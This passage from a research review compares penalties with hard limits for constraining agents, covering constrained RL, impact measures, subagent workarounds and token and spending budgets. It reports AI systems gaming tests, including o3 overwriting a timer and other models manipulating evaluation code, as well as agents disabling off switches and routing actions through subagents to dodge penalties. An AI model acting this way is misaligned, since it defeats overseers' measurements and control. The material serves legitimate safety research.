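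Because of this bias, they adjust the weight using the actual harm in each episode, not the predicted harm. In the base example, if the agent's model predicts two thirds of the true harm and the weight also depends on that prediction, the agent settles at x = 6. If the weight depends on the true harm, the weight rises to 9 instead of 6, and the agent settles at x = 4. A correct record can therefore make up for a model with the wrong scale. If the record also shows only two thirds of the harm, the agent settles at x = 6 again.

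### A cost model that misses the harm

Feedback fails if the cost model can't distinguish a harmful action from a safe one. Shmueli and Shperberg show this using a one-step problem with two actions and a limit of zero.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Score at any weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The harmful event is rare, so the model's training data contained no examples of it, and the model predicts a cost of zero for the unsafe action. When the agent picks that action, the recorded cost is 1 and the weight rises by α. The scores don't change, because the weight is multiplied by the predicted cost of zero. The agent therefore picks the unsafe action again, and the cycle repeats with the weight rising forever.

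A fixed penalty fails in the same way, but developers can at least tell from a rising weight that something is wrong. If the recorded cost also misses the harm, the weight stays at zero, so they get no warning.

A model that barely detects harm causes a different problem. Suppose it predicts a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action. The agent will switch to the safe action once the weight passes 100, which takes 10,000 rounds if α is 0.01. Now add a third action that is harmless and earns 0.5, but for which the model also predicts a cost of 0.01. The third action's score reaches zero at a weight of 50, where the unsafe action still scores 0.5. A weight high enough to stop the unsafe action therefore also rules out the useful one.

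### Fixed weights against adjusted weights

HASARD is a benchmark of six tasks that an agent sees in first person, each with three levels of difficulty and a limit on cost. Yu and colleagues list results for PPOCost, which includes a penalty for cost in the reward, and for PPOLag, which uses the standard rule for adjusting the weight. Four of the 18 settings show how the two methods differ:

| Task and level | Limit | Cost, penalty in reward | Cost, adjusted weight | Reward, penalty in reward | Reward, adjusted weight |
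|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush, level 2 | 5 | 0.03 | 5.72 | 0.01 | 28.75 |
| Collateral Damage, level 1 | 5 | 24.04 | 5.61 | 68.71 | 29.09 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, level 3 | 5 | 19.79 | 5.26 | 49.95 | 19.27 |
| Precipice Plunge, level 1 | 50 | 0.69 | 44.96 | 237.72 | 147.24 |

Across all 18 settings, the average cost under the fixed penalty ranged from 0.1% of the limit to almost five times the limit. The adjusted weight controlled cost far better, keeping the average within 15% of the limit in 15 settings, but the average usually settled slightly too high and met the limit in only three. The fixed penalty met the limit in 11 settings, although in three of those the agent earned almost no reward. On the first level of Precipice Plunge, the fixed penalty was better on both counts.

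Shmueli and Shperberg ran a more controlled test in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight. The measured harm was the number of units lost, and the limit was zero. They rescaled the estimated effects of each action on reward and harm so that a weight of 1 gives both equal influence. Without this rescaling, a penalty weight has no meaning on its own.

| How the weight was set | Final weight | Average cost | Battles won |
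|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Standard rule, real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Standard rule, predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| PID control, real cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

No method met the limit. The fixed weight of 1 did slightly better than the standard rule, whose weight rose too slowly to reach 1 in the time available. With PID control, the weight passed 8 within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned the task, and they learned to avoid combat instead. The cost also included surviving units if any enemies remained at the end, so avoiding combat led to the maximum cost of 8, which was higher than the cost with no penalty.

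They repeated the test with HalfCheetah, the running robot, and a limit on speeding. With a limit of 5, the standard rule ended at 3.6 times the limit, while all six runs with a fixed weight of 1 met it and earned about the same reward. With a limit of 25, the standard rule met the limit, and the fixed weight was stricter than necessary, losing 10% of the reward in one set of runs and 25% in another.

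The agents in both tests learned from a model that underestimated costs, so this is indirect evidence about wrong measures. The test didn't vary the size of the error, though, and the standard rule could use the real cost. It shows that a well-chosen fixed weight can beat a slow adjustment rule, but not which would do better if the recorded cost were wrong.

### When the task changes

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on a simulated three-lane road. The reward was for driving at a set speed. Other preferences, such as staying in a lane and keeping a distance from other cars, were combined into a single score that was supposed to stay below 1. One version included the score in the reward as a penalty, and the other set a limit of 1 on it.

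They then changed the situation in two ways. In the first, the car had to pull over to the right instead of keeping its speed. It didn't pull over with the original penalty, which was too strong for the new reward. In the second, three vehicles blocked the road. The penalised car tried to drive between them to keep its speed, while the car with the limit stopped before the blockage.

Lindner and colleagues also tried a range of penalty weights in each of the three situations. Each needed a different weight to get the best result with a score below 1. Even then, the smallest workable weight they found gave less reward than the limit did in all three. One possible reason is that the best permitted way to drive lay in a dent in the trade-off curve, where no penalty weight could select it.

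*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives two theoretical reasons why penalties may not carry over between tasks. In the paper's setting, a designer watches experts perform various tasks under the same limits and wants to apply those limits to a new task. The usual way to learn from experts is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which their behaviour is optimal.

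Their first proposition is that in some problems, any reward function found this way also makes an unsafe policy optimal. Suppose action A has a cost of 0, action C has a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. If the reward for C is 1 higher than the reward for A, the best policy under the limit is to choose each action half the time. A new reward function makes this mixture optimal only if it gives both actions the same reward. But then choosing C every time is also optimal, even though its average cost is 1, twice the limit.

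The second proposition is that there may be no single penalty that works for two tasks, even if the designer knows both rewards. In the same example, suppose C earns 1 more than A on the first task and 2 more on the second. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy is still an equal mixture on both tasks. To make the actions equal in value, the penalty on C would have to be exactly 1 on the first task and exactly 2 on the second.

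CoCoRL infers limits from safe demonstrations. If two policies are within a limit on expected cost, so is any mixture of them. CoCoRL therefore treats every mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and picks the one that performs best on the new task.

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with a penalty learned by inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated four-way junction. In one test, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the new task was to drive straight on. In another, the other drivers were very defensive in the demonstrations and very aggressive in the test. CoCoRL was consistently safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. Crashes also reduced reward, and the cars with the learned penalty usually avoided them, but these cars ignored speed limits and drove too close to others. Their violations became much more common when the task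 changed. Lindner and colleagues think this is because the size of the penalty was no longer right.

This comparison favours the limit partly because of how each method learned. CoCoRL allows only mixtures of observed behaviour, which makes it cautious by design. When its search found no policy within those mixtures, the car waited before the junction and earned no reward, a fallback that the penalty method lacked.

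Both driving studies changed the task or the surroundings but kept the measure of harm correct. They tested a change in the benefit, a case where the base example also favours a limit. Their results provide no evidence about what happens when the measure misses some of the harm or records only half of it. An experimenter could test this by applying a penalty and a limit to the same distorted measure of harm and recording the true harm separately.

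### A penalty large enough for any task

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large enough penalty is sufficient on its own. It studies tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, where the designer wants the chance of ending in an unsafe state to be as low as possible.

In one example, the agent loses 1 point for every step, and an unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the agent goes straight there, because that ends the task sooner. With any penalty above 2, it goes to the goal.

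They prove that in general the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below the smaller of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps before the task ends under any policy that is sure to finish. C is the controllability, roughly the smallest difference a change of policy can make to the chance of a safe ending. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, D is 20 and C is 1, the penalty has to be more than 22. If outcomes depend more on chance and C is only 0.1, the penalty has to be more than 220.

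A penalty of this size works for every task in the same environment whose rewards stay within the range. This is consistent with the result that a shared penalty may not exist, because that result concerns limits that allow some harm. A large penalty can replace a ban, but not a limit that allows moderate harm, such as the one that selected option B in the first example of a dent.

D and C are hard to calculate without a full model of the environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the agent predicts. In simulated navigation, their agents learned to complete the tasks while avoiding unsafe states, whereas methods with an explicit limit on measured harm often exceeded it. However, larger penalties slowed learning in a small grid world.

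The method relies on a signal that correctly identifies unsafe states. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, and a harmless route to it has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. A penalty of 22 reduces the expected value of that route by 1.1, which is more than the goal is worth. If the signal misses an unsafe state, a penalty of any size will not apply to that state.

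## Impact measures

Impact measures score any change an agent makes to the world, and are meant to spare designers from listing every possible harm in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that such lists fall short because people who write a marking scheme for a task can't foresee every way an agent might go wrong, such as putting unrequested items in a shopping cart. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents made unintended changes to the code in up to 59% of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10%, often while appearing to complete the task.

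In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an early general score for impact. Their agent maximises u − μR, where u is the benefit, R is the impact and μ is the penalty weight. They measure impact by comparison with a world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. One version of R takes millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measures how much the agent changes the probability of any combination of their values. They hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

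Armstrong and Levinstein also cap the benefit, so the penalty implies a limit on impact. If the benefit runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the agent never accepts an impact above 1/μ, because the penalty, μ times the impact, would exceed anything it could gain.

### Two formulas and a small gridworld

Relative reachability measures how many states of the world the agent can no longer reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

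(1/N) × Σₓ max(0, reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x)).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. The value of reach(s, x) is γⁿ, where n is the fewest steps needed to get from s to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can't get from s to x, reach(s, x) is zero.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and score an action a in state s as

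Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, wait).

Qᵢ is the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after the action. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses.

A grid of four squares has A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The agent starts at A and has to reach D, moving horizontally or vertically. A vase stands on B and breaks if the agent steps there. This world has seven states. The vase is intact in three of them, with the agent at A, C or D, and broken in the other four, with the agent on any square.

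With γ = 1, the agent can reach all seven states from A, but only four after stepping on B. Relative reachability therefore gives that step a score of 3/7, or 0.43, and gives a step to C a score of zero. With γ = 0.9, the scores are 0.39 and 0.06, because moving to C puts some states one step further away.

Suppose AUP uses two auxiliary goals: reaching D with the vase intact, and reaching B. A goal n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ.

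| Agent's move | Value of reaching D with the vase intact | Value of reaching B | AUP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Step to C | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Step to B | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

If only losses counted, the last two scores would be 0.05 and 0.47.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the score then includes changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the dish off the belt.

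The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline may give the agent a reason to undo its own good work, as the next example shows. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so it counts an action's effects only once.

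Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline in three gridworlds. These are the results for relative reachability with discounting:

| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box that can get stuck in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Rescues the vase, then breaks it | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

They tuned the penalty weight separately for each gridworld, using a performance score that included the side effects and was hidden from the agent. The table therefore shows what each baseline can achieve when the designer can measure true harm while choosing the weight, and a designer who could do that in real use would have little need for an impact measure.

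Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after its action. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent disables its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Comparing one step ahead gives an unscaled score of 1, while comparing with the eventual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. An agent that looked only one step ahead failed this test.

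Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash. An agent driving there would incur no penalty for spilling coffee if its actions were compared with inaction, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that simulating inaction can make a safe plan look harmful. For example, a robot that jumps appears unable to prepare to land.

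### Offsetting

In the vase gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Relative reachability without discounting avoided offsetting because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and therefore incurs no penalty.

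Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens a front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction with simulated futures, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues suggest allowing an agent to undo the side effects of its methods but not the consequences of completing its task. This requires distinguishing the two kinds of effects, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

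A limit removes the incentive to offset only when it isn't binding. Suppose a rescued vase adds 0.3 to the score at every step, and 18 steps remain. Under a penalty, leaving the vase intact adds a penalty of 5.4λ, so the agent has an incentive to put it back on the belt. Under a limit of 0.5 on the score at any moment, the agent can leave the vase off the belt. But rescuing a second vase would bring the score to 0.6, so the agent would let the first vase break before rescuing the second. A limit of 5 on the total score would make the agent break even a single rescued vase before the end. A limit of 0.2 at any moment would prevent the rescue altogether.

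### Acting through a second agent

Relative reachability and AUP score impact by what the agent itself could do, so an agent can keep its score low by having something else act for it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) demonstrates this with a robot that must press a blue button. Its impact score depends on how easily it could press a red button, which is eight squares away at the start. The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one.

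With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of reaching the red button is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, from the start, eight squares away, and 0.9 from the square next to the button. If the measure penalises gains in ability, the short route raises the robot's score by 0.47. But the robot can build a second robot and send that one instead. The first robot stays at the start, so its own ability doesn't change and its score stays at zero.

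This works only if the builder gives up control of the second robot. If the builder could order it to press the red button, the builder's own ability would rise whenever the second robot came near. The builder also has to avoid a penalty for the construction. In Armstrong's solution, it programs the second robot to do nothing until the builder has clearly chosen not to go for the red button. The score is calculated as if the builder does go for the button, so it doesn't change.

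A measure that penalises only losses is harder to get around, because the builder has to keep its own abilities. In one of Armstrong's examples, there is only one set of legs. If the builder gives its legs to an independent robot, it can no longer reach the red button, and the measure penalises the loss. If the robot still obeys the builder, the builder can send it to the button, and so has kept the ability that the measure protects.

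This protection depends on the inaction baseline. Under stepwise inaction, the builder can finish the second robot and then wait forever. Because waiting is the baseline, the builder's penalty is then zero whatever the second robot does, even if the measure penalises only losses. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out two further problems. An agent could persuade a human to act for it, and a powerful agent could do something drastic while keeping its ability to reach most states.

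A penalty that ignores gains doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is switched off can do nothing, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. Penalising gains therefore makes an agent easier to shut down but gives it a reason to act through others. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* avoids this trade-off by scoring the state of the world, regardless of who changed it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that AUP protects the agent's own options, and proposes a design that puts a limit on harm to others ahead of the agent's objective.

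When the score is zero, neither a penalty nor a limit restrains the second robot, but they differ in how much reason they give the original robot to build it. Under a limit of 0.5 on the gain in ability, the original robot can take the short route itself, so it doesn't need a second robot. Under a penalty, it avoids a penalty of up to 0.47λ per step by sending the second robot instead. A limit of 0.4 would also give it a reason to build the second robot, because it could not take the short route itself.

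### Harm that the score does not register

Random auxiliary goals work only if the harm affects the agent's ability to achieve some of them. Suppose the auxiliary goals in the four-square grid are to reach C and to reach D, whether or not the vase is broken. The AUP score for stepping on B falls from 0.53 to 0.105, slightly below the 0.111 for stepping to C. Both routes score 0.216 over the whole journey, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to spare the vase, and any limit that lets it reach D also lets it break the vase. As in the earlier example of unmeasured activity, neither a penalty nor a limit can act on a harm that the measure leaves out.

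An impact measure based on features of the world's state can fail by giving weight to the wrong features. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that predicts its actions will slightly shift the Earth's mass and, over a billion years, substantially change the planets' orbits. If the measure is based on how much mass moves, killing every human would count as trivial in comparison.

The same measure can work much better on some tasks than on others. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and change. The side effect they measured was damage to green cells, which the agent's reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while moving at random. On four tasks, AUP reduced damage to 28%, 39%,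 63% and about 75% of what an unpenalised agent caused.

On the task where AUP had its weakest result, a crude penalty for any cell that differed from its starting state prevented much more damage, though the agent earned less reward. Nothing in that task changed unless the agent changed it, so the crude penalty closely tracked the harm. In the one task where cells also appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. The AUP agent did 39% as much damage there as the unpenalised agent and earned 11% more reward.

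Naiff and Goel give an argument for a limit on impact. If the agent has to stay below the limit, the measure needs to be accurate mainly below it. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and a catastrophe that should score 6 scores only 0.6. The limit still rules it out, while a penalty would be a tenth of what it should be. But a limit doesn't rule out harms that the measure misses or scores below the limit.

Some recent benchmarks test for each harm separately instead of using a general score. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) pairs each coding task with a program that checks for a particular harm, and counts the runs in which the agent both completes the task and causes the harm. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes side-effect checks for agents that operate a computer. In these checks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often prioritized visible progress over avoiding side effects, in one case using up all the machine's storage.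 Researchers could run an impact measure alongside such tests to find which harms it misses.

### Small steps and large totals

A limit on each step can still allow a large change if the agent makes it gradually. Suppose an agent drains 1% of the water left in a reservoir every day, and the score is the share of the original water lost that day. A daily limit of 1% never stops it, and after 100 days 63% of the water is gone. The total doesn't appear under a stepwise inaction baseline, because each day's comparison starts from the current level. A penalty of λ times each daily score adds up to 0.63λ over the 100 days, so it reflects the total. A limit of 10% on the total would stop the agent after ten days.

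A limit on the total score can allow damage if ordinary movement adds to the score. Suppose each ordinary step scores 0.11, as in the AUP example, and a task takes 50 steps. The designer then has to allow a total of 5.5. A shortcut that saves four steps but breaks a vase scores 0.53 for one step and 0.11 for each of the other 45. Its total is 5.48, which is within the limit. A penalty would also favor the shortcut, because its total is lower. Relative reachability without discounting avoids this problem, since reversible steps score zero.

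Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of AIs could have a large combined impact even if each is limited to a low one. They also propose using this deliberately. To deflect an asteroid, one AI would calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical, each acting as if the other were switched off. Each would predict that its own output changes nothing, because the laser would miss with only one coordinate, but with both it would hit the asteroid.

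### Choosing a number

AUP scales its score so that 1 corresponds to losing all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In most of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could attain nothing after that, so the final step scored 1 and was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The step was worth 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, but agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal. A limit below 1 on each step's score would have stopped every agent from finishing, unless the designer exempted the final step.

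Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties because a limit can block useful actions. In their example, an agent should avoid breaking a vase but has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose each breakage scores 0.43 on the impact measure, walking around the vase reduces the agent's reward by 1, and making the omelette adds 50. Any penalty weight from 3 to 116 then leads the agent to spare the vase and make the omelette. No limit on a single breakage can produce this behavior, because it either allows both breakages or forbids both. The penalty works here because the agent gains so little by breaking the vase, and it would fail too if the agent gained as much from that as from the omelette.

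A limit can work better than a penalty when there are several vases. Suppose there are ten, and ignore the agent's position. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so relative reachability without discounting gives a score of 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for all ten. Each further vase adds less to the score. If the agent gains 2 from each vase it breaks and the penalty weight λ is 10, breaking one loses 3 overall, but breaking all ten gains about 10, so the agent breaks them all. A limit of 0.4 on the score protects every vase, and a limit of 0.6 allows the agent to break one.

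Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering a penalty weight step by step can skip the range of safe weights, as it does with options A, B and C. If the measure ranks the options correctly, raising a limit from zero would reach B before C, which is a reason to prefer limits for tuning.

Sometimes no setting of an impact penalty is both safe and useful. If people notice that an AI has acted, their reactions could change politics or later research, so any visible action might have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic environments, even ordinary movement can change the distant future. An agent that is better at predicting such effects has more reason to do nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's intended message out of the impact score, but then the score does nothing to make the message safe.

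### Setting the weight from observed harm

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combines an impact penalty with a limit on observed harm. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each possible action and a cautious default. The penalty on an action is λ times the total difference between its scores and those of the default. After each action, the system adjusts λ by the standard rule, using the observed harm. The designer therefore has to set an acceptable rate of harm instead of a value for λ or a ceiling on the impact score.

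In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software bugs. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The penalty was based on ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the least thorough patch was the default.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Vulnerable patches chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
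| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but this greatly reduced its benefit. With a target of 5%, it fixed only 2.3 percentage points more bugs than the default did.

Another experiment compared an adjusted weight with a fixed AUP weight in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's path changes with the seasons. The agent harmed animals in about the same share of steps under both (22.9% with the adjusted weight and 22.5% with the fixed one), but it earned more reward with the adjusted weight (70 compared with 62). In one comparison of 70 steps in summer, when animals were plentiful, the adjusted weight led to less harm (61 compared with 88). In winter it led to more harm (55 compared with 19), while the agent explored almost twice as many squares.

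The smaller the difference between the overseers' scores for a harmful action and for the default, the higher the weight has to be. If the harmful action gains at most 1 over the default and the scores differ by at least 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough to prevent it. Errors can reduce that difference by up to twice their total size, so errors totalling 0.2 could leave a difference of 0.1, which needs a weight of 10. If no difference remains, no weight is enough, as is also the case when a cost model misses the harm.

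The method also relies on accurate reports of harm after each action, though its guarantee weakens only gradually if the reports are noisy or late. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls the long-run rate of harm. The weight rises only after harm occurs, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

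## Resource counts

A computer can count tokens, seconds, dollars or operations almost exactly, so a resource count avoids most of the measurement problems of an impact score. The error comes from using the count as a proxy for harm. Two runs of an agent can take the same number of steps, or two models can receive the same amount of training, and one can be far more dangerous than the other.

### Output length in language models

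Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long answers cost money and make users wait. The token count closely tracks the cost and the wait, but it doesn't show which tokens helped.

In training, the model attempts each problem several times and learns to produce more attempts like those with the highest reward. A length penalty subtracts a little from the reward for every token. With a token budget, an attempt keeps its full reward if it stays within a token limit and gets no reward if it goes over.

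Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The model uses 3,000 tokens on an easy problem that needs only 500, and a hard problem needs 6,000. A budget of 4,000 tokens gives the model no direct reason to shorten the easy answer and makes the hard problem unsolvable. A penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens rewards the model for cutting the easy answer to 500 tokens. But it also subtracts 0.6 on the hard problem, so trying to solve it is better than giving up at once only if the model's chance of success is above 60%.

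*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) generalizes this to cases where accuracy rises smoothly with length and levels off at some length L*. A penalty of λ per token then stops the model where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. The slope at L* is zero, so any positive λ stops the model before it reaches its best accuracy. This is a fault only if λ overstates the harm of using another token. A budget set at L* would lose no accuracy, but L* differs from problem to problem and nobody knows it in advance.

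*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a token limit with a length penalty. Under the limit, the model had to solve three problems in one response of at most 5,120 tokens. A long answer to an easy problem left less room for the others, so the model had a reason to be brief well before it reached the limit. When trained instead with a penalty proportional to length, the model learned to write as little as possible, and its accuracy fell to zero.

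Yang and colleagues conclude that hard constraints fundamentally outperform penalties for controlling length, but their evidence comes from only two penalty settings. Relative to a maximum length penalty of 1, accuracy had a weight of 2 in the first setting and 5 in the second, and correct formatting had a weight of 1 in both. In the first setting, a short, well-formatted guess scores about 1, and a full-length response beats it only if more than half its answers are right, so the reward favors a collapse to short guesses on difficult problems. In the second setting, the full-length response needs only a fifth of its answers to be right, so the training process may also contribute to a collapse. When all the attempts at a set of problems are equally accurate, they differ only in length, so the model learns only to write shorter responses.

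Token limits have their own side effects. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens. They call this a length penalty, but it is a limit in the sense used here. At the start of training, the model scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half the problems, mostly because its responses exceeded the limit, and so it learned nothing from those problems. Later, easy problems dominated training, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, and accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues fixed this by changing the training method, for example by discarding problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. Responses then grew longer, towards the limit, and accuracy recovered.

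The table shows four models' results with a budget. The models differ in size (given in billions of parameters) and starting point. AIME and Olympiad are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Study and model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 1.5 billion | AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8,482 | 3,173 |
| Yang and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Olympiad | 62.1% | 62.9% | 7,017 | 2,969 |
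| Yang and colleagues, 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 20,773 | 17,498 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7 billion | Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |
| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 9,899 | 3,867 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 33.3% is a difference of two problems. The savings in length are much too large to be chance. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model also used words such as "wait" and "however" about a quarter as often as before, which suggests that it checked its work less. The change did no harm on problems with known answers, but nobody tested whether it would on work where mistakes are harder to notice.

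With the improved training method, Liu and colleagues also tried three gradual length rules from earlier work. Each traded accuracy for shorter answers along much the same curve as the plain cut-off, which took the least computation to train because generation could stop at the ceiling. The training method mattered more than the choice of length rule. But all three gradual rules had a target length, so this test doesn't cover a constant penalty per token.

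Another approach is to adjust the penalty or limit to each problem's difficulty, so that it targets wasted tokens more accurately. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) sets a high penalty on problems the model usually solves and a low one on problems it usually fails. This halved the average number of tokens without a significant loss of accuracy, and did better on the hardest problems than a fixed budget or a uniform penalty. Liu and colleagues similarly varied their limit, setting it at 2,000 tokens for easier problems and 4,000 for harder ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's average length fell further, from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 55.6% to 53.9%.

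A user may also want to choose the length limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to keep to whatever length its prompt states. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same method with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A model trained this way can still exceed the limit, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to stop its output externally.

### Limits on an agent's time and spending

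The same distinction matters more for agents, which can act on the computer that does the counting. Suppose an agent may run for one hour. The operating system can end its process at that point whatever the agent does. Alternatively, a script can write the start time to a file in the agent's workspace and send the agent an instruction to stop when the hour is up, but an agent that can edit the file can give itself more time. Similarly, a prepaid account blocks payments once it is empty, while a log of expenses that the agent keeps is accurate only if the agent records them correctly.

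*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with a test's timer when asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program appeared to run almost infinitely fast, but it only returned an answer that the scoring system had already computed. On one such task, METR found that o3 had either overwritten the timer or copied the answer in 6 of 24 runs. Humans who tried METR's tasks also failed, on rare occasions, to start their clocks on time.

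Running time acted as a penalty in this test. Every reduction raised the score, so the model could always gain from a lower reading. If the test had only required the program to finish within ten milliseconds, the model would have had a reason to tamper with the timer only if its program really took longer.

METR found cheating of any kind in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass, but the second set may also have been harder. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, which is a good reason to move the timer out of the model's reach instead of adding an instruction. METR also prefers repairing a loophole to penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the penalty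 favours cheating that the monitor misses.

Later models have continued to manipulate tests. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. According to gentic.news, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would rise to about 13 hours if METR counted runs in which the model manipulated the evaluation code. Those runs involved the scoring code, not a limit on time or money.

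Even a limit enforced from outside can miss some of the resources the agent uses. If the limit ends the agent's process after an hour, a job the agent started on a rented server may keep running. If it allows each agent $100, an agent that can launch ten others has $1,100 to spend. A limit on the account that pays for the server and all the agents covers both cases, as long as the agent can't open another account.

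Spending also becomes a worse measure of activity as prices fall. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, of the research organisation Epoch AI, that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks, and the price of a new capability initially falls faster. At this rate, an agent with a $100 cap could buy work that would have cost $1,300 a year earlier. Keeping its activity constant would require lowering the cap to about $8. A charge on each dollar spent also weakens, because falling prices cause a proportional error in the measure, like the halved reading in the base example.

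### Training compute in law

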